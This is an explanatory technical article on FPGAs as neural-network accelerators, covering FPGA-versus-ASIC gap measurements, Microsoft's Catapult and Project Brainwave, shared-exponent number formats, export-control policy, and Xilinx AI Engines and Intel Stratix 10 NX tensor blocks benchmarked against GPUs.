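# FPGAs as AI accelerators: Xilinx, Altera and Microsoft's Project Brainwave

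## What an FPGA is and how it compares with GPUs and custom chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer can change after manufacture. On most chips, the factory permanently fixes the transistors and the wires between them. An FPGA has many small general-purpose circuits and switchable wires, and a configuration file determines what larger circuit they form, so an FPGA can be part of a radio base station in one product and a video encoder in another. Two Californian companies, Xilinx and Altera, long dominated the business.

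In the late 2010s FPGAs also became serious candidates for running artificial intelligence. Microsoft installed them across its data centers and ran neural networks on them in a system called Project Brainwave. Their two competitors were the graphics processing unit (GPU), a programmable chip with thousands of parallel arithmetic units, and the application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip with fixed circuits designed for one kind of task. GPUs and ASICs ended up with most of the work, partly because of how an FPGA uses its silicon.

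### Inside the chip

The basic element of an FPGA is the lookup table (LUT), a tiny memory that stores an output for every combination of its inputs. For example, one column of a binary addition has three input bits, one from each number and a carry, which make eight combinations. Eight stored bits (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) give the sum digit, and another eight in a second table give the carry. Loading different bits into a table changes the logic it performs. Each table has a flip-flop beside it, a circuit that holds one bit from one clock tick to the next. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) measured Altera's Stratix II, in which each logic module has a flexible lookup table and two flip-flops, and eight modules form a cluster.

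Lookup tables can do any arithmetic, but a multiplier takes many of them. Manufacturers therefore add hard blocks, which are circuits fixed at manufacture for common jobs. The most important for neural networks is the DSP (digital signal processing) block, which multiplies numbers and adds up the results. Small blocks of memory spread among the logic keep data close to the circuits that use it. The VC1902, a large chip in Xilinx's Versal family, has 899,840 lookup tables and 1,968 DSP engines, according to AMD Xilinx's *Versal ACAP AI Core Series Product Selection Guide* (2022). Its two main kinds of memory block hold a total of 164 megabits, or about 20 megabytes. It also has 400 AI Engines, hard processors that Xilinx added for this kind of multiplying and adding.

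A mesh of wires with programmable switches connects all these parts and takes up most of the space. Kuon and Rose modeled a chip similar to the Xilinx Virtex-E and found that the lookup tables and flip-flops filled only 3.4% of the area of a cluster and its neighboring wiring, while the rest was there to make the connections programmable.

To use an FPGA, an engineer describes a circuit in a hardware language such as Verilog. Software translates the description into lookup-table contents, assigns each piece a place on the chip and finds routes for the wires. It saves the result in a configuration file, and loading a new file gives the chip a new circuit. Producing the file can take hours for a large design. The speed of the finished circuit varies with the random starting point of the placement, so Kuon and Rose ran the software five times for every design and kept the fastest circuit.

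### One layer of a neural network, laid out three ways

A neural network is a stack of layers, and most of the work in a layer is multiplication and addition. Each output *y* of a simple layer is a weighted sum of all the inputs *x*, passed through a function *f*:

*y*ⱼ = *f*(*b*ⱼ + *w*₁ⱼ*x*₁ + *w*₂ⱼ*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙⱼ*x*ₙ)

The weights *w* and the offsets *b* are numbers the network has learned. The function *f* can be as simple as replacing negative results with zero.

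Suppose the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Its million weights, at eight bits each, take up one megabyte, which fits in the memory blocks of a large FPGA. An engineer can give each output its own multiplier and put that output's weights in a memory block nearby. On every clock tick, one input value goes to all 1,000 multipliers. Each multiplies it by the matching weight and adds the product to a running total. After 1,000 ticks the totals are complete, and a small amount of logic built from lookup tables adds the offsets and applies *f*. At 250 million ticks a second, the layer takes about four microseconds. The chip fetches no instructions, because the sequence of operations is built into the wiring.

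The wiring also limits the speed. Sending one value to 1,000 places at once needs long, slow connections. Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018), in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, built several such designs on an Intel Arria 10 FPGA. The fastest, modeled on an Intel accelerator, avoided these connections by passing each input from one processing element to the next, and ran at 336 to 345 megahertz. A design that fed many elements at once, and filled about three quarters of the chip's general logic, ran at 186 to 197 megahertz.

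A GPU computes the same layer by running a program, a stream of instructions to load weights, multiply, add and store the result. A new network needs only new software, and well-tuned libraries for the common operations already exist. But fetching instructions and moving data takes circuitry and energy, and a GPU works at the number sizes its designers chose. On an FPGA, an engineer can build a multiplier for 8-bit weights and 16-bit inputs, or for a width that no GPU offers.

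An ASIC can use the same layout as the FPGA without the switches. Its wires run straight from one circuit to the next, its memories are exactly the size the design needs, and the saved area can hold more multipliers. According to Boutros and colleagues, Google's Tensor Processing Unit, an ASIC for neural networks, had almost 17 times as many multiply-and-add units as the FPGA in Microsoft's first Catapult system and ran at 3.5 times the clock frequency. But nobody can rewire an ASIC when researchers invent a new type of layer.

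### Training, inference and batch size

Training finds a network's weights by running the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights. Inference runs the finished network on new inputs. Training may take weeks without anyone waiting on a single calculation, but during inference a user or a car often needs the answer promptly.

Batch size, the number of requests a chip processes together, therefore matters. At batch 1, the chip serves each request alone, as soon as it arrives. In the layer above, one request uses each weight once. If the weights are in external memory, the chip has to fetch a million of them to answer one request, and its multipliers are idle much of the time. With 96 requests in a batch, the chip uses each weight it fetches for 96 multiplications. This raises throughput, but the first request has to wait for the others.

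How much a batch helps depends on the network. Boutros and colleagues compared batches of 96 images with single images on their copy of the Intel design, using three image-recognition networks. The larger batch raised throughput by a factor of 4.2 on AlexNet and 1.8 on VGG-16, but hardly at all on ResNet-50. Layers like the one above hold 96% of AlexNet's weights and about 8% of ResNet-50's. The other layers in these networks are convolutions, which apply a small set of weights repeatedly across an image and so reuse them even when processing a single image.

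An FPGA that holds all of a network's weights in on-chip memory doesn't have to fetch them from external memory, so it doesn't need to process inputs in batches to spread out those fetches. Microsoft built Brainwave on that idea. FPGAs also had a reputation for low power. Boutros and colleagues cite a comparison in which an Nvidia Titan X GPU drew up to five times as much power as an Arria 10 while running AlexNet. Power alone isn't enough to judge efficiency, though, because a GPU that drew five times the power and processed five times as many images in the same time would use the same energy per image.

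### What programmability costs

Kuon and Rose, at the University of Toronto, made the standard measurement of the gap between FPGAs and ASICs. They gathered circuits from public collections and university projects and ran each one through two sets of design tools. One set produced a layout for the Stratix II FPGA, and the other produced one for an ASIC built from a library of ready-made logic cells. Both chips used 90-nanometer transistors. To keep the comparison fair, Kuon and Rose excluded any circuit for which the two sets of tools differed by more than 5% in the number of registers. The table gives the average ratio of FPGA to ASIC, using the fastest grade of FPGA for the delays.

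| Parts of the FPGA that the circuit used | Area | Delay | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables and flip-flops only | 35 | 3.4 | 14 |
| Also hard multipliers | 25 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Also hard memories | 33 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Also both | 18 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

With the slowest FPGA speed grade, which Kuon and Rose consider the fairer comparison with an ASIC, the delay for pure logic rises to 4.6 times the ASIC's. An FPGA that matched the ASIC's speed by running copies of the circuit in parallel would need about 119 times the silicon (35 times the area × 3.4 times the delay), even if the work divided perfectly.

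Hard blocks narrow the area gap because a hard multiplier is effectively a small piece of ASIC inside the FPGA. Only its connections to the rest of the chip are programmable. Kuon and Rose estimate that a design using every block on the Stratix II would be about 4.7 times as large as its ASIC equivalent, assuming that large memories take no more area than in an ASIC and other hard blocks take twice as much. Hard blocks do little to increase speed, partly because signals must travel to their fixed positions.

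Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz repeated the comparison for neural networks eleven years later. They rebuilt three published accelerator designs from scratch, adapted each to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and ran the nine resulting circuits through the design tools for an Arria 10 FPGA and a 28-nanometer ASIC. The FPGA versions took 8.7 times the area on average. The ASIC versions computed 2.8 to 6.3 times as fast when memory could keep up. With a single bank of ordinary external memory, their average speed advantage fell to about two times because both versions spent much of their time waiting for data.

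These results probably make the FPGA look better than it is. The Arria 10 uses a newer, 20-nanometer process, and the area estimate assumes that its logic shrinks ideally from an older chip. More important, the ASICs were direct copies of designs tuned for FPGAs. A team designing an ASIC from scratch could have fit in many more multipliers.

Memory buffers took three to five times as much area on the FPGA as on the ASIC, while the convolution engine, which does most of the arithmetic, took 13 to 31 times as much. The Intel-style design did best because it used the adders inside the DSP blocks as well as the multipliers, and so put about 72% of its engine into hard circuitry. The other two designs put 32% and 35% into hard circuitry and built the rest from lookup tables. Most of the designs also ran out of DSP blocks before anything else, and even an FPGA with an emphasis on DSP gave those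 blocks only 5% of its core area. Boutros and colleagues recommended more DSP blocks, with better support for low-precision numbers. Intel later went further by building tensor blocks, which are hard circuits for AI arithmetic, into its Stratix 10 NX FPGA. *Beyond Peak Performance* (Boutros, Nurvitadhi and colleagues, 2023) tested that chip against Nvidia GPUs.

### When a custom chip pays

The main advantage an FPGA has to offset such a wide gap is that its buyer does not have to pay for designing a chip. Kuon's doctoral thesis (2007) describes the trade-off as low one-off engineering costs in exchange for a higher cost per unit. The break-even volume is the cost of designing a custom chip divided by the saving per chip.

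To illustrate with invented numbers, if an ASIC cost $100 million to design and each chip saved $2,000 compared with an FPGA doing the same work, a company would recover the design cost at 50,000 chips. If it needed only 10,000, it would save $20 million on hardware but lose $80 million overall, while at 200,000 it would come out $300 million ahead.

Uncertainty about volume also favors the FPGA. If the company thinks it is equally likely to need 80,000 chips or 10,000, the average is 45,000, and the ASIC loses money on average. Only chips that the company can use before the design goes out of date count toward these totals. This was a concern in the 2010s because, within a few years of AlexNet, new networks introduced branching paths, batch normalization and layers that add separate branches together, none of which an accelerator built for AlexNet had to support. A company could adapt an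 FPGA by loading a new configuration, but with an ASIC it might have to pay for a second design.

FPGA makers spread the cost of design over many customers. This favors FPGAs over an ASIC that a company designs for itself, but not over GPUs, whose makers do the same.

### FPGAs as "AI chips" in policy

By 2020, the three types of chip had fairly settled roles. In *AI Chips*, an April 2020 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann wrote that developers mostly used GPUs for training and FPGAs for inference, while ASICs could be designed for either. They estimated that such chips, as a group, had tens to thousands of times the speed and efficiency of central processors (CPUs). They equated a thousandfold gain in efficiency with 26 years of CPU improvement at the pace of Moore's Law, the doubling of transistor counts about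 every two years.

Khan and Mann, who were interested in export controls, argued that software, data and algorithms spread too easily for a government to restrict. That left hardware, and the United States and a few allies controlled the supply chain for advanced chips. A companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020), calls those chips strategic assets and includes FPGAs because, like GPUs and AI-specific ASICs, they could run advanced AI quickly and at tolerable cost. FPGAs fit the category loosely, since an ordinary FPGA becomes an AI chip only when someone loads a neural-network design into it, and the same part may also be sold for telecoms equipment.

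US export rules later drew the line by performance, so a fast enough FPGA gets no exemption for being an FPGA. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, already had an entry for programmable logic devices and corrected its wording in a notice reproduced by Justia (2020). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) then added controls aimed at advanced computing chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the main entry, 3A090, and added paragraphs to nine other entries for products that meet 3A090's performance limits but belong elsewhere on the list.

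It is unclear whether any FPGA on sale exceeds the export-control thresholds for total processing performance. Leading GPUs far exceed them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, calculates that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are almost ten times over. The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Its main provisions restrict exports to overseas data centers that rent significant computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, and require licenses for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil.

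## How Microsoft ran neural networks on FPGAs: Catapult and Brainwave

Microsoft first used FPGAs on a large scale to speed up its search engine, Bing, in a project called Catapult. In a trial it reported in 2014, the company added a small board with an Altera Stratix V FPGA to each of 1,632 servers in a working data center. *A Reconfigurable Fabric for Accelerating Large-Scale Datacenter Services* (Putnam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team rewrote more than 30,000 lines of Bing's ranking software by hand as FPGA circuits. This software scores each web page that might answer a query.

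The job needed seven FPGAs in a row, with an eighth as a spare. The first held 43 small circuits that all read the same page at once and computed nearly 4,500 features, such as how often a search term appears. The next two combined the features in mathematical expressions, one compressed the results, and three ran a machine-learned model that produced the score. The expressions varied too much between models for engineers to build a circuit for each, so they filled an FPGA with 60 small processors made of programmable logic and ran the expressions as software.

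Of the 1,632 servers, 672 did the ranking. With FPGAs, each could score 95% more pages than with CPUs alone while finishing 95% of queries within Bing's time limit. At an average load, the time within which 95% of queries finished fell by 29%. The boards added 10% to a server's power use and less than 30% to its total cost, so Microsoft got at least 1.5 times as much ranking per dollar (1.95 ÷ 1.30). Putnam and colleagues had also considered GPUs, but each server had power and cooling for only a 25-watt card. GPUs also work best when they apply one instruction to many pieces of data, while the feature circuits applied many different instructions to one page.

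### An FPGA on every network cable

The first design linked the FPGAs in groups of 48 through their own cables. The cables were expensive, a failed board disrupted its neighbors, and no FPGA could directly reach one outside its group. *A Cloud-Scale Acceleration Architecture* (Caulfield, Chung and colleagues, 2016) described a replacement. The new design put an FPGA between each server's network card and the switch at the top of the rack, so all of the server's network traffic passed through it. Each FPGA could also send messages to any other FPGA in the data center without involving a CPU. A round trip took less than 3 microseconds on average among 24 machines and less than 20 among 250,000.

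This made it easier to justify buying an FPGA for every server. Unused FPGAs could go into a shared pool for services that needed several, and every FPGA could also do network jobs such as encryption. However, circuits for networking, memory and other common functions took up 44% of each chip, and a faulty configuration could cut a server off from the network until someone restarted it remotely. Microsoft tested 5,760 servers with a month of copied Bing traffic, during which two FPGAs failed permanently. It then installed the design in most of its new servers.

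### How Brainwave handles a request

Brainwave, which Microsoft announced in August 2017, used this pool of FPGAs to run trained neural networks. Before any request arrives, a developer trains a network in a framework such as TensorFlow, and Brainwave's compiler converts it into a graph of operations. The compiler then splits the graph into pieces that fit in an FPGA's on-chip memory (Chung, Fowers and colleagues, *Serving DNNs in Real Time at Datacenter Scale with Project Brainwave*). Operations that the FPGAs don't support go to CPUs.

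The compiler also splits matrices that are too large for one chip. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, which the compiler can split into four 500 × 500 blocks. Each block handles half of the inputs and half of the outputs, and adding the partial results in pairs gives the same answer as the full matrix. Brainwave loads the weights into on-chip memory and keeps them there between requests, a technique called pinning. If one FPGA runs out of memory, the developer can add another. The group of FPGAs gets a network address, and servers send requests directly to it.

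On each FPGA, the request goes to a soft processor, which is built from the FPGA's own circuits. A small control unit issues instructions such as "multiply this vector by that matrix" or "apply this function to every element." A scheduler expands each instruction into thousands of smaller operations and sends them to tens of thousands of multipliers. On the largest version in 2017, one instruction could trigger over a million operations, about 130,000 on each clock tick for ten ticks. Fowers, Ovtcharov and colleagues later reported more than seven million operations from a single instruction in *A Configurable Cloud-Scale DNN Processor for Real-Time AI* (2018). The products flow directly into the circuits that add offsets and apply functions, and a final instruction sends the answer back over the network.

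Microsoft used a soft processor rather than a separate circuit for each network, because designing an efficient circuit takes a lot of work by hand. A new network usually needs only a new program, and Fowers and colleagues wrote one for a common type of layer in just under 100 lines. If researchers invent an operation that the processor lacks, engineers can change the processor. According to Chung and colleagues, Microsoft deployed modified versions every few days or weeks.

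### Why single requests leave a GPU idle

Many of Microsoft's networks for text and speech were recurrent. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. The two common types are the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Both multiply the state by large matrices at every step and must finish each step before starting the next.

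At batch 1, a GPU that keeps the weights in external memory can compute only as fast as it fetches them. If it reads 500 gigabytes a second and each weight takes four bytes, it fetches 125 billion weights a second. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the GPU performs 0.25 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's Titan Xp, the GPU in Microsoft's main comparison, could perform 12.1 trillion, so about 98% of its capacity would go unused. A larger batch would use more of that capacity but would not make any single request finish sooner.

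Pinning avoids the fetching. The Intel Stratix 10 280, a large FPGA from Altera, which Intel had bought, has 11,721 memory blocks, each with 512 rows of 40 bits. Together they hold 240 million bits, or 30 megabytes. Each block can supply one 40-bit row per clock tick, so at 600 megahertz they supply 11,721 × 5 bytes × 600 million, or about 35 terabytes a second, 70 times the rate of the GPU in the example. Brainwave's published tests on this chip ran at 250 to 300 megahertz, where the same calculation gives 15 to 18 terabytes a second.

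Pinning doesn't require an FPGA. Fowers and colleagues point out that Baidu had kept recurrent weights on the GPU chip during training, although the GPUs had less room for them. They also write that a fixed chip could use all but one of Brainwave's techniques, and at a higher clock speed. The exception, which depends on reconfigurable logic, is tailoring the processor to a model, for instance by changing the length of its vectors or the format of its numbers.

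### Numbers that share an exponent

Thirty megabytes holds only 15 million weights at 16 bits each. Microsoft fit more by using block floating point. An ordinary floating-point number has a sign, a mantissa that holds its digits, and an exponent that sets its scale. In block floating point, a group of numbers shares one exponent. Brainwave could store 128 numbers with a single 5-bit exponent, so each number needed only its own sign and a mantissa of two to five bits.

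Take the weights 0.70, −0.45, 0.26 and 0.05. A 2-bit mantissa can count from 0 to 3, so with a shared step of 0.25 the weights round to 3, −2, 1 and 0 steps. Suppose the inputs are 1.0, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which are 2, 1, 3 and 1 steps of 0.5. The multipliers then work only with small whole numbers:

(3 × 2) − (2 × 1) + (1 × 3) + (0 × 1) = 7

Scaling the total once, at the end, gives 7 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, compared with the exact answer of 0.89. Multipliers this small fit easily into lookup tables and DSP blocks, and no circuit has to line up the exponents of individual products. Chung and colleagues calculated that 2-bit mantissas raised the Stratix 10's peak speed to nearly eight times its peak with 16-bit whole numbers.

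The format also made pinning practical. With 2-bit mantissas, a weight takes just over three bits, so the chip's 30 megabytes can hold nearly 80 million weights. The largest GRU in Microsoft's 2018 tests had about 48 million. They take up 18 megabytes in this format but would need 95 at 16 bits, more than three times the chip's capacity.

Such formats lose some accuracy, as with the weight of 0.05 that became zero. Three of Microsoft's production models lost 1% to 3% of their accuracy with 3-bit mantissas, but brief retraining restored it. In *Pushing the Limits of Narrow Precision Inferencing at Cloud Scale*, Rouhani, Lo and colleagues (2020) reported losses below 1% with a family of these formats called Microsoft Floating Point. They used it in web search and question answering, and it also worked with transformers, the networks behind today's large language models.

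Current GPUs support a closely related format. *M2XFP* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Meta proposed a version with two levels of shared scaling. Microsoft then developed the Microscaling (MX) formats with AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to *MXDOTP* (2025). The Open Compute Project, an industry group, published them as a standard. *MX+* (2025) likens their shared exponent to the one in Microsoft's earlier format.

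In an MX format, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale. The smallest version, MXFP4, gives each number four bits, which can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. With a shared scale of 1/8, the four weights above become 0.75, −0.5, 0.25 and 0.0625. The smallest one doesn't round to zero because each number also has its own tiny exponent. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and AMD's MI350X multiply MXFP4 matrices directly, according to *CertiSum* (2026). *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) trained language models with MXFP4 weights and 6-bit values elsewhere, with a small loss of accuracy. Unusually large values remain a problem because one of them sets the scale for its whole block. *M2XFP* identifies this as a serious limit on accuracy for language models at four bits.

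### How Brainwave compared with GPUs

For the 2017 announcement, Microsoft ran a large GRU on a pre-production Stratix 10 280 with 80,000 multiply-and-add units at 300 megahertz. This gives a peak of 48 teraflops (trillion operations a second). The network needed 39 billion operations and finished in just under a millisecond at a batch size of 1. *Microsoft unveils Project Brainwave for real-time AI* (Burger, 2017) gave the sustained speed as 39.5 teraflops, which is 82% of the peak. These operations used 2-bit mantissas, so they are much simpler than the 32-bit operations in a GPU's usual rating. Chung and colleagues expected production chips to reach 550 megahertz, but the tests published in 2018 still used a pre-production chip, running at 250 megahertz.

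For those tests, Fowers and colleagues ran recurrent layers from DeepBench, a set of benchmarks from Baidu, and compared the times with published results for the Titan Xp. The largest GRU, with 2,816 numbers in its state and 750 steps, took 2.0 milliseconds on Brainwave and 178.6 on the GPU. Brainwave used 75% of its peak capacity, while the GPU used 3.3%, close to the estimate from memory speed above. Brainwave was about 90 times faster because it had four times the peak speed and 23 times the utilization. The FPGA drew at most 125 watts, half the GPU's rated power.

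The comparison put the GPU at a disadvantage because it used 32-bit numbers and so had to move about ten times as many bits per weight. In *Serving Recurrent Neural Networks Efficiently with a Spatial Accelerator* (2019), Zhao, Zhang and Olukotun tested Nvidia's newer V100 with 16-bit numbers. They also simulated Plasticine, a reconfigurable chip made of ready-made arithmetic pipelines and memories instead of lookup tables. For Brainwave, they reused Microsoft's measurements. The table gives times in milliseconds at batch 1.

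| Layer (state size, steps) | Brainwave | Titan Xp | V100 | Plasticine (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (2,560, 375) | 0.99 | 74.6 | 23.6 | 1.97 |
| GRU (2,048, 375) | 0.95 | 51.6 | 17.7 | 1.28 |
| GRU (1,024, 1,500) | 3.79 | 59.5 | 33.8 | 1.44 |
| LSTM (2,048, 25) | 0.074 | 5.27 | 1.55 | 0.106 |
| LSTM (256, 150) | 0.43 | 1.99 | 1.69 | 0.042 |

On layers with a state of 2,048 or more, the V100 was about three times as fast as the Titan Xp but still took 19 to 24 times as long as Brainwave. Better GPUs and shorter numbers therefore close only part of the gap. On the smallest layer, Brainwave was only four times as fast as the V100. Each Brainwave step takes 2.5 to 3 microseconds whatever the size of the layer, so most of its multipliers do no useful work on a small one. Engineers could build a version with shorter vectors, but they would have to rerun the slow FPGA design tools.

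Plasticine was faster than Brainwave on the small and medium layers and slower on the largest, where Brainwave's use of numbers with very few bits helped most. Zhao and colleagues sized the simulated Plasticine chip to match the Stratix 10's memory and peak 8-bit speed. They estimated that it would need less than half the Stratix 10's area, even with older 28-nanometer transistors. If the simulation is right, recurrent networks benefited from plentiful on-chip memory and direct connections between circuits, but had little need for wiring that engineers can configure at the level of single bits.

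Larger batches helped the GPU. The Titan Xp still used less than 13% of its capacity with batches of four requests, but with batches of 32, Brainwave no longer had the higher utilization on every benchmark. Fowers and colleagues argue that a live service can't wait for 32 requests. In image recognition, a batch of 16 was enough to put a GPU ahead. On a version of ResNet-50, an Arria 10 FPGA running Brainwave processed 559 images a second at batch 1, against 461 for Nvidia's P40 GPU. With batches of 16, the P40 processed 2,270 a second and took 7 milliseconds per batch, plus the time to collect the images. A service that could accept that delay would process about four times as many images a second on the P40 as on the Arria 10 at batch 1.

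### From Bing to retirement notices

By 2018, Microsoft was running Brainwave on tens of thousands of machines. Bing used it for models that find passages answering a search query. On CPUs, a reduced version of one model, TP1, finished 95% of requests within 9 milliseconds. Brainwave ran a version more than ten times as large in 0.85 milliseconds. It also ran a larger version of a second model, DeepScan, in 5 milliseconds, compared with 15 for the smaller version on CPUs. Chung and colleagues give no figures for the same models on GPUs.

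Microsoft opened a preview of Brainwave to customers of its Azure cloud in May 2018. Feldman (2018) reported in *Microsoft Launches FPGA-Powered Machine Learning for Azure Customers* that the preview was available in only one region. Customers could use it to train and run ResNet-50, according to iTnews' *Microsoft to provide FPGA accelerated real-time Azure AI*. Microsoft later offered Brainwave on Data Box Edge, a device that customers install on site. Data Center Knowledge named the supermarket chain Kroger, the physics laboratory Fermilab and the manufacturer Olympus among the early testers.

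The cloud service later became generally available. The PyPI page for Microsoft's deployment software, *azureml-accel-models*, lists five supported networks, all of which process images: ResNet-50, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and SSD-VGG. Customers were therefore getting Brainwave for the kind of work where it had the smallest advantage over a GPU, and the list does not include the recurrent networks that produced its best results.

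Microsoft has since withdrawn much of what it sold. Microsoft's *Tutorial* listed February 2024 as the end-of-life date for the FPGA version of the edge device, by then called Azure Stack Edge Pro, and recommended GPU models to new customers. The deployment software probably lost support too, because its last listed version number, 1.56.0, suggests that it belongs to version 1 of the Azure Machine Learning development kit. Microsoft stopped supporting that version on June 30, 2026, according to Board's *Azure ML*.

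Azure also rents out machines with Xilinx FPGAs that customers program themselves. This service is separate from Brainwave and became generally available in 2021. Microsoft's *NP family* page says the machines will shut down on May 31, 2027, and the three replacements it recommends all use Nvidia GPUs. These notices apply to customer products and give no date for the end of Brainwave inside Bing.

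They also don't cover the FPGAs that handle Azure's network traffic. According to Computerworld's *Microsoft takes step towards delivering FPGAs service* in 2018, every Azure compute server installed since late 2015 had an FPGA, and Microsoft was using them for software-defined networking, in which software controls how traffic moves between machines. An FPGA used this way can process packets as they pass through, even if it never runs a neural network.

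## How Xilinx and Altera rebuilt their chips for AI and changed owners

Xilinx and Altera responded to GPUs by adding more fixed circuits for neural-network arithmetic to their FPGAs, since multipliers built from programmable logic took too much space. Xilinx put an array of small processors beside the programmable logic, while Altera, which Intel had bought in 2015, put denser multipliers inside it. AMD bought Xilinx in 2022, and Intel sold control of Altera in 2025.

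### Xilinx's AI Engines

The VC1902, the Versal chip described earlier, has a grid of 400 AI Engines. Each is a small processor that runs its own program. It can execute up to seven instructions per clock cycle, and its vector instructions apply one operation to many numbers at once. According to *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (Taka, 2026), each engine has 16 kilobytes of program memory and 32 kilobytes of data memory. It can also directly use the data memory of three neighbors, for a total of 128 kilobytes of data memory. Switches carry data between engines that are farther apart, and a separate on-chip network connects the grid to external memory.

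Engineers program the engines in C or C++. AMD's *AI Engine* puts the compile time in minutes, whereas a large design in programmable logic can take hours.

With 8-bit numbers, each engine can do 128 multiplications and 128 additions per tick. At 1.25 gigahertz, the array's 400 engines therefore have a peak of 400 × 256 × 1.25 billion, or 128 trillion operations a second (TOPS). AMD advertises 133 TOPS in *AI Inference with Versal AI Core Series*, which matches the same calculation at 1.3 gigahertz. The chip's conventional DSP engines add only about 7 TOPS, according to *Efficient Approaches for GEMM Acceleration on Leading AI-Optimized FPGAs* (Taka, Gourounas and colleagues, 2024).

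Keeping 400 engines supplied with data is difficult. Only 39 of the grid's 50 columns connect to the programmable logic. Taka and colleagues wrote software that multiplies large matrices by splitting them into blocks. It sends each block to several engines at once and adds up partial results inside the array, so less data has to move between the array and the programmable logic. In one layout, four of every five engines in use multiply, and the fifth only adds their results. The best design reached 77 TOPS, or 60% of the array's peak.

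AMD's own figures for a complete network are lower. For ResNet-50, AMD assumes in its brief that the engines reach 40% of their peak. The VC1902 processed 6,471 images a second at an estimated 87 watts. AMD calculated that this was 2.7 times as many images per watt as an Intel Agilex FPGA, but it measured only its own chip and projected the speed of Intel's.

The second version of the engine, AIE-ML, doubled the number of 8-bit multiplications each engine performs per clock cycle to 256. The third version performs 512 and also supports MX number formats. AMD lists 184 TOPS for the largest chips in its second Versal AI Edge generation, which have only 144 engines. It sells the AI Edge chips for automated driving, factories and medical equipment.

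### Altera's tensor blocks

Intel's Stratix 10 NX, announced in 2020, kept the usual FPGA layout but replaced the DSP blocks with tensor blocks. Each tensor block has 30 8-bit multipliers, compared with two in an ordinary Stratix 10 DSP block. Intel used that ratio to advertise "up to 15X" more computing performance. The chip has 3,960 tensor blocks. If each does 30 multiplications and 30 additions per clock cycle at 600 megahertz, the peak is 143 TOPS, slightly above the VC1902's.

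Thirty multipliers need 60 numbers on every tick. But the tensor block has the same connections to the rest of the chip as the block it replaced, and its main input can take only ten 8-bit numbers at a time, so it reuses data. Registers hold ten numbers for each of three groups of ten multipliers, and the ten numbers arriving at the input go to all three groups at once. Meanwhile, a second set of registers takes three ticks to fill with numbers for the next round.

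For example, the registers can hold ten numbers from each of three requests while the network's weights arrive at the input, so each weight is used for all three requests. This arrangement fits 15 times as many multipliers into a block. However, it works best with a batch of at least three requests, whereas Microsoft had designed Brainwave to serve them one at a time.

Taka and colleagues also multiplied matrices on the NX and reached 68 TOPS, 48% of its peak. Its best energy efficiency was 1.35 TOPS per watt, compared with 0.94 for the VC1902, even though Intel made the NX with 14-nanometer transistors, which are older than the VC1902's 7-nanometer ones. These tests kept all the data on the chip. The NX has another advantage for larger matrices, because its high-bandwidth memory can deliver 512 gigabytes a second, while the VC1902's external memory can deliver about 102.

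The NX was harder to program because Intel's tools for turning C-like code into circuits did not support its tensor blocks. Engineers had to write designs that used the blocks in a hardware description language. The NX also lacked many of the high-precision functions of ordinary DSP blocks, which made it less useful for other work such as filtering signals.

Intel made a smaller change in its next family, Agilex. Boutros and colleagues describe a mode that lets its DSP blocks do four 9-bit multiplications at once. The DSP blocks in a later member, Agilex 5, compute several sums of products, as tensor blocks do, but keep many of the older functions, so a customer can use the same chip for radio signals and a neural network.

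### The Stratix 10 NX against Nvidia's GPUs

In *Beyond Peak Performance*, first published in 2020, Boutros and colleagues compared the NX with two Nvidia GPUs, the T4 and the larger V100. All three chips had peak speeds of 125 to 143 TOPS, using 16-bit numbers on the V100 and 8-bit numbers on the other two. The tests covered recurrent networks, stacks of simple layers, and single matrix-vector multiplications.

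The team rebuilt Microsoft's Brainwave soft processor to use 8-bit integers and adapted it to the tensor blocks. The new processor had two cores that each handled three requests, so its natural batch size was six. The table shows the average speed of the NX relative to each GPU.

| Batch size | Compared with T4 | Compared with V100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.3 times | 9.3 times |
| 6 | 24.2 times | 11.7 times |
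| 32 | 5 times | 2 times |
| 256 | 1.6 times | 0.7 times |

At batch 6, the T4 averaged 1.5% of its peak speed and the V100 averaged 3%. Their tensor cores, Nvidia's circuits for multiplying matrices, have no direct connections to each other, so they have to combine partial results through the GPU's main memory and wait for one another at each step. On the FPGA, wires carry partial results straight from one tensor block to the next. Large batches spread the GPU's waiting time over more requests, and at batch 256 the V100 was ahead.

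Boutros and colleagues report that the NX's utilization at batch 6 averaged 37% of the soft processor's peak of 40.3 TOPS. That peak is lower than the chip's advertised 143 TOPS because the soft processor used only 2,240 of the chip's tensor blocks for the main multiplications and ran them at 300 megahertz instead of 600. Average utilization was about 10% of the chip's advertised peak. The fastest result, 32.4 TOPS on a recurrent network with 1,792 numbers in its state, was 80% of the soft processor's peak and 23% of the chip's.

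The FPGA also received requests directly from the network, while the GPUs received them through a host computer. Including data transfer, the NX was 15 to 25 times as fast as the V100 on recurrent networks with 8 steps, and 5 to 6 times as fast with 256 steps. The two cards drew about the same power: 54 to 70 watts for the FPGA board and 35 to 72 watts for the V100, most of which was idle.

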